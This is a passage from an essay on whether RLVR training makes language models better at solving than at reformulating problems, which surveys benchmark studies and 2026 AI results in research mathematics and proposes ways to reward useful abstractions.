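This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If a fifth of attempts are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts have an average advantage of 1.46 and the others −0.36.

The proof holds whatever distinguishes the two groups of attempts, so one group could be attempts that reformulate the problem and the other attempts that don't. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier conclusion that RLVR can strengthen a representation that helps with the present problem, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for a concept whose benefits come later.

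The effect also stops before all the reasoning is sound. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. Yet on a typical question of this kind, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Once every attempt in a group has the right answer, they all get the same reward, so GRPO can't favor the attempts with better reasoning and the remaining errors stay.

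### What later experiments changed

Several papers from 2026 suggest that both answers in this dispute may be partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. Some problems that the untrained model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. This kind of comparison needs fresh attempts from the untrained model as a control. If that model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It then has a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts, which would make the problem look newly solvable without any training.

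Limits on response length also affect these comparisons, because a response that is cut off counts as wrong. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that trained and untrained models have their responses cut off at sharply different rates. For one pair, doubling the limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens halved the share of the untrained model's responses that were cut off, to 15.5%. It also removed about 0.7 log-odds of the trained model's apparent lead when each model gets one attempt, which means the shorter limit had roughly doubled the trained model's advantage in the odds of a correct answer.

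In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic comparison on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while a second method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, the second method fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with GRPO. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that training on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve. But any new representation probably came from the teacher, as with the solution openings described earlier.

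Evidence on larger models is limited. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning and finds that RLVR's advantage narrows at 32 billion parameters, where it may only reflect more efficient sampling. But the trained model solved about 88% of the GSM8K test problems at that size, which left less room for an advantage to appear. Wen and colleagues found their clearest gains at the same size on much harder problems. Outsiders generally can't repeat these comparisons on the leading commercial systems, because they lack access to the versions from before RLVR.

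### Planning and carrying out a solution

We would learn more about reformulation by measuring which part of problem solving has improved than by counting correct answers again. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, divide problem solving into planning a series of steps, executing them without errors, and verifying the result. They trained Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and studied planning and execution on MATH-500, a set of school-level competition problems.

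GPT-4.1-mini graded planning by listing the essential steps of a reference solution and checking whether each attempt included them all. If an attempt did, GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the model had carried out the steps correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Execution improved much more than planning with model size, and GRPO also improved execution more than planning. After training, the models made fewer elementary mathematical and basic logical errors, but about as many errors in high-school mathematics as before. Their answers also became less sensitive to irrelevant wording. Before training, one model's chance of solving a problem depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block".

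The gains were largest on problems of middling difficulty. On training problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 40% of attempts, the success rate rose by 45 percentage points. But GRPO made only two previously unsolved problems in the training sample solvable, and none in the test set. Qin and colleagues call this limit the "coverage wall". They measured it by giving each model 64 attempts per problem at its best sampling temperature, which controls how varied its responses are.

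If execution counts as solving and planning as something closer to reformulating, this result fits the predicted imbalance, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Planning was already good on MATH-500, so it had less room to improve than execution did. The grading also favours the expected route, because a model that found a shorter solution in a new representation would omit some of the reference steps and lose credit for its plan. Qin and colleagues argue that problems at this level mostly have only one approach, which makes such cases rare but also makes the benchmark a poor place to look for reformulation.

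They then built an artificial task to find out when reinforcement learning can get past the wall. Each question gives a starting state and a disguised series of actions. The model has to work out the actions and apply them using a table of transitions it learned earlier. Its earlier training also included hints that usually pointed to the right action, but these hints are unreliable in the reinforcement learning and test questions.

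In this task, GRPO expanded the set of solvable questions only slightly. The set expanded more when Qin and colleagues removed the misleading hints or reduced the number of possible actions. Where the set was already growing, quadrupling the training data made it grow much more. The model could then try unfamiliar actions often enough to succeed, and apply what it learned to questions with a similar structure. This fits the earlier calculation that GRPO can reinforce a rare idea only if the model sometimes produces it.

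In the artificial task, the model only has to choose actions from a fixed list. This leaves out the hard part of reformulation, which is introducing something that isn't on the list. McCarthy's formalization of the chessboard problem, for example, had no symbol for colour, so colouring the board meant adding one. Getting past the wall in this task shows that RLVR can teach new combinations of known moves, but not that it can supply a new kind of move.

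### Problems that defeat the familiar method

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) comes closer to testing new representations. The benchmark generates problems from 40 templates and tests three ways of going beyond the training problems. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, and compositional problems combine two skills that the model learned separately. Transformative problems resemble the training problems but require a different approach.

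One transformative pair involves counting words. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. In the test, it has n − 1 copies each of three letters and must count the words of length n. The number of cases grows quickly with n, so it is easier to start with all 3ⁿ words of length n over three letters and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. This is the same kind of small reformulation as the colouring, because the solver counts what is excluded instead of what is allowed.

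Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder versions. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on problems that required combining skills rose much less, typically by about 6 points, and did not rise at all for one pair of skills. On transformative problems, accuracy remained low after training, often at 0%.

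The most striking result concerns the rank of a matrix, the number of its independent rows. Training raised one model's accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points, but its accuracy on the transformative versions, which called for a different method, fell from 70% to about 40%.

*OMEGA* provides the strongest direct evidence among these experiments that training improves solving more than reformulating, but its design makes such a result likely. The familiar method worked on every training problem, so training didn't reward the model for learning when to abandon it. Adding, for each method, problems it can't solve would reward switching and might change the result. Sun and colleagues suggest gradually introducing compositional and transformative problems during training. Their experiment tested whether a habit of reformulating appears without that encouragement, in a small model and on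 a narrow set of problems.

The results also show how hard it is to force a model to reformulate a problem. In one transformative setting, the model's score improved by 10 points, but its working showed that it still used the naive method and succeeded only on simple variants where that method happened to work. Someone who looked only at the score would have counted this as an improvement in reformulating.

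### Scoring the reformulation itself

A more direct approach is to change how a problem is stated and measure the effect. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition and gave them to 18 models. All the models lost accuracy, and they lost the most when the rewriting changed the core of the problem and not just its surface. Stronger models didn't close this gap. Hao and colleagues infer that the main remaining weakness is carrying a proof plan over to a changed setting. This tests how well models cope with someone else's reformulation, and it compares different models instead of one model before and after training.

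*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tests whether a reformulation can make a problem easier. It gives eight models the same instructions in every condition and changes only the representation of the problem, so a difference in accuracy comes from the representation and not from a better solving strategy. Rules limit the changes, and the answer used for scoring stays hidden. This design measures how much a reformulation helps a solver, but a test of reformulating also needs the model under test to write the reformulation.

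*Ask-E* instead tests how well a model poses questions. The model has to write a question that one of two solver models can answer and the other can't. The solvers may be weaker than the model that writes the question, so the test could remain usable as models surpass people. But the test rewards a model for judging difficulty well, whether or not the answer is worth having. A question that asks for the product of two long numbers might separate the solvers just as well as Gomory's question about removing squares from a chessboard.

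### A test with three conditions

A solver that stays the same throughout could separate the quality of a reformulation from the ability to solve. The solver would attempt each problem under three conditions. The success rates here are invented for illustration:

| What the solver receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 20% |
| The problem and an expert's reformulation | 70% |
| The problem and the tested model's reformulation | 30% |

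If the expert's reformulation adds 50 points and the model's adds 10, the model's reformulation scores 20%. A useless reformulation scores zero, a confusing one scores below zero, and one better than the expert's scores above 100%. The experimenters would run the test on the model before and after RLVR, and measure how often each version solves the problems by itself.

Suppose RLVR raises the model's own success rate from 25% to 60%, but raises the solver's success rate with the model's reformulations only from 30% to 32%. The reformulations now close 24% of the gap instead of 20%, which would be good evidence that training improved solving much more than reformulating. If the solver's success rate rose to 55% instead, the reformulations would close 70% of the gap, and the hypothesis would fail for reformulations of this kind.

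Using the two versions of the model as solvers too would put both abilities on one scale. Each version would solve problems using its own reformulations and the other version's, giving four pairings. If replacing the old solver with the new one raises the success rate by 25 points, and replacing the old writer with the new one raises it by 2, the gains can be compared directly because both are measured on the same problems. Scores from two unrelated benchmarks can't be compared this way.

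The biggest risk in this test is that the model might solve the problem and include the solution in its reformulation. For the chessboard, "give each square one of two colours, so that neighbours differ" is a reformulation, but "there are 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other" nearly solves the problem. A model that has become better at solving would leak more of the solution and so appear better at reformulating. Hiding the answer from the model doesn't prevent this, since the model can work it out. A safer method is to have the model reformulate one problem, then give the solver that reformulation with related problems that have different answers, such as boards of other sizes with other squares missing. A control in which the solver gets a plain paraphrase of similar length would show how much it gains from extra text alone.

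The solver should be neither very strong nor very weak, because the gap disappears if it can solve the problems without help or can't use even the expert's idea. Using several solvers would make the results less dependent on any one model. The problems and the expert's reformulations should be unpublished, because otherwise the model may recall a known trick. Each version of the model should write many reformulations per problem. The average would show how often it finds a good one, and the best would show whether it can find one at all, much as pass@1 and pass@k do for answers.

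The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 independent problems and one attempt at each, the difference between success rates of 30% and 35% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A five-point improvement could be distinguished from chance, but the two-point improvement in the example could not. More attempts per problem would help, but the main difficulty is probably finding enough problems for which an expert can supply a useful reformulation.

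Giving the solver related problems also tests part of what makes a definition useful, because the same reformulation has to help with more than one problem. The test would still miss a concept's usefulness in another field. It would also miss a better question, because the solver is scored on answering the original one. For example, a model that responded to the chessboard problem by proposing Gomory's question would score no higher than one that proposed nothing.

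## Judging the record of AI in research mathematics

Mathematicians can recognize a useful definition or a better question even when nobody asked for one, so research mathematics may reveal AI abilities that benchmarks miss. In 2026, language models went from settling technical questions to producing proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. People had already posed nearly all of these questions. It is harder to tell whether the solutions also contain reusable concepts, partly because almost nobody has read the longest proofs.

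### Ten questions from unpublished research

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, released ten research questions under the name First Proof. The specialists who supplied the questions had found the answers but not published them (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Anyone could submit solutions from an AI system.

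Daniel Litt, who helped check the submissions, estimated that all the attempts together had correctly solved six to eight of the ten questions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes this estimate along with Litt's reservations. One answer was more or less available in the literature, and another question was a minor variant of earlier work. OpenAI did not know which of its solutions were correct. Litt found only one credible solution in the proof language Lean, and a person had orchestrated it by hand.

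Litt also saw that people often develop useful new objects and terminology while writing a solution, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". A reader can normally pick out the main ideas and obstacles in a human solution, but in the models' solutions they are often completely unclear.

This comparison is valuable because people and models answered the same questions, but it is one reader's impression, not a count. The questions also came from the mathematicians' own projects, so they may have needed their new objects for other parts of the work, while the models saw only the question. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, describes the questions as closer to technical lemmas, which a paper usually settles in a few paragraphs or pages. Problems of that size seldom require a new concept. If the mathematicians introduced new objects anyway,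 they probably did so to understand or explain the solution.

### Two problems from Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which have become a popular target for AI systems. Problem 1196, which he posed in 1966, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {4, 6, 9}, in which no number divides another. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it.

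Here a reformulation seems to have hindered people. Several commenters cited by Castelvecchi say that earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability theory. The model solved it in its original terms. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

The case shows that an inherited reformulation can hinder progress, but not that problems are generally easier in their original form. When a whole field adopts one representation, its members tend to try the same methods and miss the same alternatives. The probabilistic version may still be better for related questions. Also, few people may have seriously tried the original version before the model succeeded with it.

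Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says the solution implicitly links whole numbers and probability. It may therefore contain a reusable idea, although Tao, not the AI, described the link. Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", which is higher praise than he had given earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of dots on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. He conjectured that a regular grid was essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs (Math Scholar, *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). Noga Alon and colleagues then checked the counterexample and explained it to other mathematicians, according to Gangloff's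 *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026).

Whether the disproof introduced a new concept depends on how much novelty one requires. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, presents it as a new application of known techniques. Most mathematicians were trying to prove the conjecture, and specialists in algebraic number theory had no particular reason to work on it. According to the essay, such a specialist would probably have found a counterexample by deliberately looking for one.

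Yet The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence that the method is reusable, even if all its parts were already known. But the model had only answered Erdős's question, and people found the second use.

### Proofs that few people can read

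The autumn results are much larger. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down because some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that they can. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalizing and checking it in Lean.

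The proof covers only versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid. The official formulation includes these versions, though most people think of the unforced ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Part of the general approach in OpenAI's proof already existed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a research programme on breakdown under an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, had also found a breakdown in the forced Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. There is a dispute over how much OpenAI's proof drew on such work. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI has denied all allegations about the proof's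 origins. None of these accounts identifies a concept that other mathematicians have taken from the proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that they don't match. At one lemma, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code it cites. A successful Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the comparison, nevertheless thinks that the code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch is a problem for anyone looking for new concepts, because people would normally learn the ideas from the paper, which Lean hasn't checked.

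In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) reports that by the end of November OpenAI had retracted some because of mistakes, and that others would be impressive enough for a Fields Medal if correct. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that just under half of the hundreds of results OpenAI released during the year came with Lean proofs and that few people, if any, fully understand them. Nobody knows yet how many useful concepts they contain.

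Another Millennium problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. It asks for a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of existence on 26 October. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the proof's techniques to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

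### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day the non-profit organization that develops Lean said that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

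The result bears directly on whether solving hard problems requires new concepts. In March, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because its proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes this remark but says it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas that work elsewhere.

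Alpöge thinks it does. His argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement about functions. Stepanov used the fact that a function can have the same zero more than once, which one can detect by differentiating the function. This has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Alpöge describes using a long chain of transformations called theta lifts instead. He credits Claude with suggesting that a sum up to X needs a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. He also says the method extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same prediction for a whole family of functions.

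If his account is right, the proof contains a new idea that works for more than one problem. But he says he guided the work to the right setting before Claude took over, so the idea wasn't the model's alone. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The generalized hypothesis is also closely related to the original, so extending the method to it is little evidence of how useful the idea would be in other fields. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains a new connection or technique, but says nobody knows where.

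### What solving a famous conjecture used to prove

Bessis argues that AI has broken an old link between theorems and concepts. Famous conjectures were so hard for people that anyone who solved one had almost certainly developed a new concept to do it. Mathematicians could therefore give credit for theorems, which are easy to judge, and get good definitions as a by-product. Bessis made his reputation by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for a class of symmetry groups, but he regards the definition that made the proof possible as his better work. If a model can solve such a conjecture without a new concept, a solution is no longer good evidence that someone has developed one.

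He expects models to do this by using what he calls the Overhang, the unnoticed connections within existing mathematics. One mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. A researcher typically reads a few hundred papers out of millions, while developers can train a model on all of them. The unit distance disproof fits this description well.

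In the spring, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that. The actual proof came sooner and was more than eight times as long. It doesn't settle his main claim, because mathematicians may still find a powerful new concept in the code, which would mean that solving at least one famous conjecture still required one.

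People also draw on the Overhang. While writing up his best definition, Bessis found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in an apparently unrelated field. He still considers this the high point of his career and doubts that originality is what matters most. By that standard, a model that connects two fields should get some credit too. People and models differ more clearly in what they do after making a connection. Bessis observes that a person usually also introduces new concepts and open problems, which give others more to build on. With the unit distance problem, people had to do much of that work themselves.

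The Overhang is also hard to test, because almost any solution looks like a combination of earlier ideas once someone has explained it. A prediction by Witten avoids this difficulty. He sees nothing comparable to Balaban's work for the mass gap, the remaining half of the Yang–Mills problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model proved the mass gap soon, it would be hard to argue that it had merely finished an existing programme.

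The essay on Schneier's site takes a similar view of the record up to August 2026. It sorts the main AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and finds no substantial new conceptual framework among them. It also predicts that this will change, probably soon. In early November, Gangloff still held that models had worked within a relatively fixed framework towards fixed objectives. Both assessments predate the Riemann proof, which is so far the strongest candidate for an exception.

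Tao and Jeremy Avigad are more concerned with what mathematicians need from a proof. Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people. He wants mathematicians to shape the technology, not just design benchmarks for it. In Castelvecchi, he says that the goal of mathematics is understanding, so a machine that only certifies theorems as true does not meet that goal.

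Tao expects AI to take over much of what mathematicians now spend their time on, and thinks they will find it wasn't the most important part of their work. He also warns of proof overload, with results arriving faster than people can check, explain and organize them. According to Math Scholar, he complains that an AI proof may have pages on something obvious but only a few sentences on the hardest step. Any new concept is probably in that step, so readers may miss it. Neither Avigad's argument nor Tao's depends on models being unable to form concepts.

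### Evidence that models contribute ideas

Some mathematicians have already found something in a model's work that they hadn't asked for. In October 2025, five of them used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a numerical score. They were studying the ways of reordering a list and wanted large values of a quantity called the d-invariant. For lists whose length is a power of two, AlphaEvolve produced a program about five lines long. When they worked out what it did, they discovered higher-dimensional cubes in a structure that people had studied for fifty years. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Jordan Ellenberg, one of the five, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

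This is good counter-evidence, because a search for a high score led to an interesting structure. The mathematicians recognized that the example AlphaEvolve found answered a better question than theirs. The case also shows why short, readable output matters, since they could analyse five lines but might never have noticed the cubes in a million lines.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues had a similar experience when they asked a system based on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case of a result in geometry. The proof was elegant and easy to follow, and they saw how to prove a much more general result from the structure it revealed. Vakil isn't sure whether the idea belongs to them or to the model.

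Researchers at AI companies are more confident. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that a year earlier people suspected language models could never go beyond their training data, and he now thinks it is a matter of time before they contribute at the level of the greatest mathematicians. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind hopes that AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. Both have a stake in the outcome, but forecasts of slow progress have done badly too. In a summer article, The Decoder said the Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof soon afterwards.

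Even Mark Sellke, who works at OpenAI, considers choosing a problem a judgement call that humans will keep making for a while. One recent exception may be a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November after months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. If it succeeds, the theory would clearly be a new framework. But Pagel wrote about it only days after he posted it, and it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the collaboration.

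### Why models might solve more than they reformulate

The pattern in these cases is roughly what one would expect from training on correct answers, but companies' desire for publicity could produce a similar pattern. Outsiders can recognize solving a famous problem as an achievement, but they need a long explanation to appreciate a good definition. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers began trying the Millennium problems after hearing vague rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. According to Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026), 25 Fields medallists said in a September statement that the aims of AI companies diverge deeply from those of mathematicians.

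The usual measures of progress add to this effect. Pagel counted how many famous problems on a Wikipedia list were solved each year. There were about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 claimed solutions in 2026, all with AI. Such a count can't include new definitions, because nobody keeps a list of concepts that mathematics is missing. It also leaves out failed attempts, and Tao has described the successes as scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures", so the count is weak evidence of how reliably models solve problems.

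Publicity can't easily explain what Litt saw in First Proof, though. The questions were obscure, and mathematicians chose them before any model had tried them. And Litt was comparing how people and models wrote their solutions, not which problems they solved.

Another possibility is that the concepts exist but haven't had time to become useful. Peter Scholze took several months or perhaps a year to find a good name for the objects he calls diamonds, and another two or three years to settle on the right definition. The Riemann proof was ten days old at the end of November, so its lack of applications means very little. This explanation works less well for First Proof, because Litt looked for new objects in the solutions themselves and didn't have to wait for anyone to reuse them. When people could understand the unit distance disproof, they found another use for its technique within a week.

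That leaves the instructions and the training reward as the likelier explanations of Litt's observation. First Proof asked for solutions, and the models supplied them. Someone could test how much the instructions matter by giving a model the same questions and asking it to introduce whatever definitions would make the solutions clearer or more general. Mathematicians would then judge both sets of solutions without knowing which instructions had produced them. If the second set contained good new objects, the model must already have been able to introduce them.

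Such a result wouldn't completely rule out the training reward as a cause. RLVR consists largely of requests for correct answers, so it could teach a model to go straight for the answer unless someone explicitly asks for more. But developers could change this habit with better instructions, so it would be a much smaller problem than an inability to form concepts.

The Riemann proof suggests how much work a stated problem can leave out. One team reportedly compressed the proof from 17 million lines of code to about 76,000, a more than 200-fold reduction (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The checker accepts both versions, so anyone who wanted only a verified proof could have stopped at the first. Turning a proof like this into reusable library mathematics would take further work.

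None of these cases isolates the effect of the training reward, because each system also differs from people in memory, speed and the number of attempts it can make. The way mathematicians work suggests that the reward alone does not explain the difference. According to Bessis, mathematicians have long received most of their credit for theorems and very little for definitions, yet they kept producing definitions because they couldn't prove hard theorems without them.

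Some mathematicians now want to change the incentives in their field. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends that universities adjust what they reward as AI alters the value of different kinds of work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want less emphasis on priority and publication records, and more on understanding and judgement. If rewarding people for theorems produced new concepts mainly because theorems were hard to prove, the same reward may stop producing them once theorems become easy to prove. This would apply both to AI agents and to a mathematician who uses ten thousand of them.

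## Rewarding a concept for its usefulness on other problems

If models can prove hard theorems without forming new concepts, developers may have to reward concepts directly. One way is to give a solver, such as a language model, a set of problems with and without a concept, and count how many more it solves with it. For a concept z and problems x₁ to xₙ, the reward is

U(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ [s(xᵢ, z) − s(xᵢ)]

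where s(xᵢ) is the solver's chance of solving problem xᵢ by itself, and s(xᵢ, z) is its chance when it can also read z. Suppose a definition raises the chance from 30% to 50% on half of the problems, but distracts the solver on the other half and lowers it from 30% to 26%. Its usefulness is then (20 − 4)/2 = 8 percentage points.

The verifier still checks only answers, so nobody has to judge the definition itself. In the earlier example of a definition that helps with 20 later problems, this reward would include all 20 gains, which ordinary RLVR leaves out.

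### The cost of measuring a small gain

A developer can only estimate these chances by having the solver make many attempts. Suppose the solver succeeds in 50% of attempts without a definition and 52% with it. With N attempts under each condition, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/N). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.71 percentage points, which requires about 9,800 attempts under each condition. Evaluating one definition therefore takes about 19,600 attempts, whereas RLVR gets a reward from every attempt.

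Training doesn't need this much certainty about each definition, because errors average out over many definitions. With 16 attempts at each of 20 problems, a definition worth two points would score higher than a useless one about 69% of the time. A model could learn from that, but each reward would take 320 attempts, and a GRPO group of eight definitions would take 2,560. If all eight are tested on the same problems, the baseline s(xᵢ) requires no extra attempts, because it is the same for each definition and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

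*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tests AI agents on financial tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions, reference material and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. With 5,280 evaluations per condition, curated skills raised the mean score by 16.2 points. Skills that the models wrote themselves raised it by 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.1. Comparing the same tasks under both conditions helped to narrow that interval, which would have been about ±1.8 points with separate samples of right-or-wrong answers. Even with this design and so many evaluations, the experiment can't distinguish a half-point gain from none.

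More attempts at the same problems also don't show how much a definition would help on other problems. If its benefit varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer needs about 200 problems to detect an average gain of two points, however many attempts the solver makes at each.

Small samples have already misled researchers about which skills are harmful. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much skills help agents on a range of tasks, and later researchers used its per-task results to drop skills that seemed harmful. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public trials, about five for each combination of task and agent configuration, and found no statistically significant loss on any task after correcting for the number of comparisons.

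They also found two tasks where the effect depended on the grader and a third with a gap in its definitions. Skills raised the pass rate on these three by an average of 74.6 points, compared with 18.7 points across the full set. A large gain may therefore partly reflect how the task is graded.

### Training a model to write useful abstractions

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to help another. The *abstraction generator* reads a problem x and writes an abstraction z, a short text with facts or procedures that might help. The *solution generator* reads x and z and writes a solution y.

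In one of their examples, the problem is to find the chance that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The abstraction is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the subset only has to contain a divisor with the factor 3⁴ and a divisor with the factor 5², which may be the same one. Of the 15 divisors, 12 lack 3⁴, 10 lack 5² and 8 lack both. The number of suitable subsets is 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904 out of 32,768, so the chance is 109/128. The abstraction reformulates the problem by replacing a condition on the least common multiple with two conditions that make the subsets easy to count.

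The two models receive different rewards:

- Abstraction generator: R(x, z) = E[Acc(y, y\*)]
- Solution generator: r(x, z, y) = Acc(y, y\*) if it has an abstraction, and 0 if it doesn't

Acc is 1 if the solution y reaches the reference answer y\* and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the solutions the solution generator might write given x and z, so an abstraction's reward is the solution generator's success rate when given that abstraction.

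The reward for an abstraction doesn't subtract the success rate without it. This makes no difference when training compares abstractions for the same problem. Across problems, however, a useless abstraction for an easy problem can score higher than a very helpful one for a hard problem.

Qu and colleagues first gave the abstraction generator a warm start, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes writes useful abstractions:

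1. Qwen3 models wrote several solutions to each training problem, and OpenAI's stronger o4-mini summarized useful patterns from them as abstractions.
2. The researchers discarded abstractions that gave away the answer. As a check, they showed a model the abstraction without the problem and confirmed that it failed in all 16 attempts.
3. They compared a solver's success with and without each abstraction, using GPT-4.1-mini, and kept those that helped.
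4. They fine-tuned the abstraction generator on the remaining examples.

The solution generator started as an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues lacked the computing power to score every new abstraction with it during reinforcement learning, so they trained the abstraction generator on batches of results collected beforehand.

### Three ways the training could fail

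Qu and colleagues foresaw that the abstraction generator might solve the problem itself and pass on the solution, so they told it not to reveal the answer and had another language model check that it didn't. But an abstraction could still give away most of the solution without stating the answer, as the count of 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other does in the chessboard problem.

The solver may also be too weak or too strong for a problem. It then fails or succeeds whichever abstraction it reads, so every abstraction gets the same score. Qu and colleagues sorted the problems by the original model's success rate and trained the solver on easy problems before moving on to medium ones. This probably kept more problems at a difficulty where an abstraction could affect whether the solver succeeded.

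The solver could still learn to ignore abstractions. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues mixed in problems without abstractions and gave every solution to them a reward of zero. On these problems, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model had any effect, which kept the solver close to its original behaviour. The solver could raise its reward only on problems that came with an abstraction, which encouraged it to use the abstractions.

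On AIME 2025, adding the zero reward raised the average score with abstractions from 36.5% to 37.5%. Ordering the problems by difficulty raised it further, to 42.5%, so the ordering seems to have mattered more than the change to the reward.

### How much the abstractions helped

The table shows accuracy without abstractions and average accuracy with four abstractions per problem. DAPO is the variant of GRPO described earlier. DeepScaleR Hard is a set of difficult problems that Qu and colleagues held back from training.

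| Solver | AIME 2025 | DeepScaleR Hard | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
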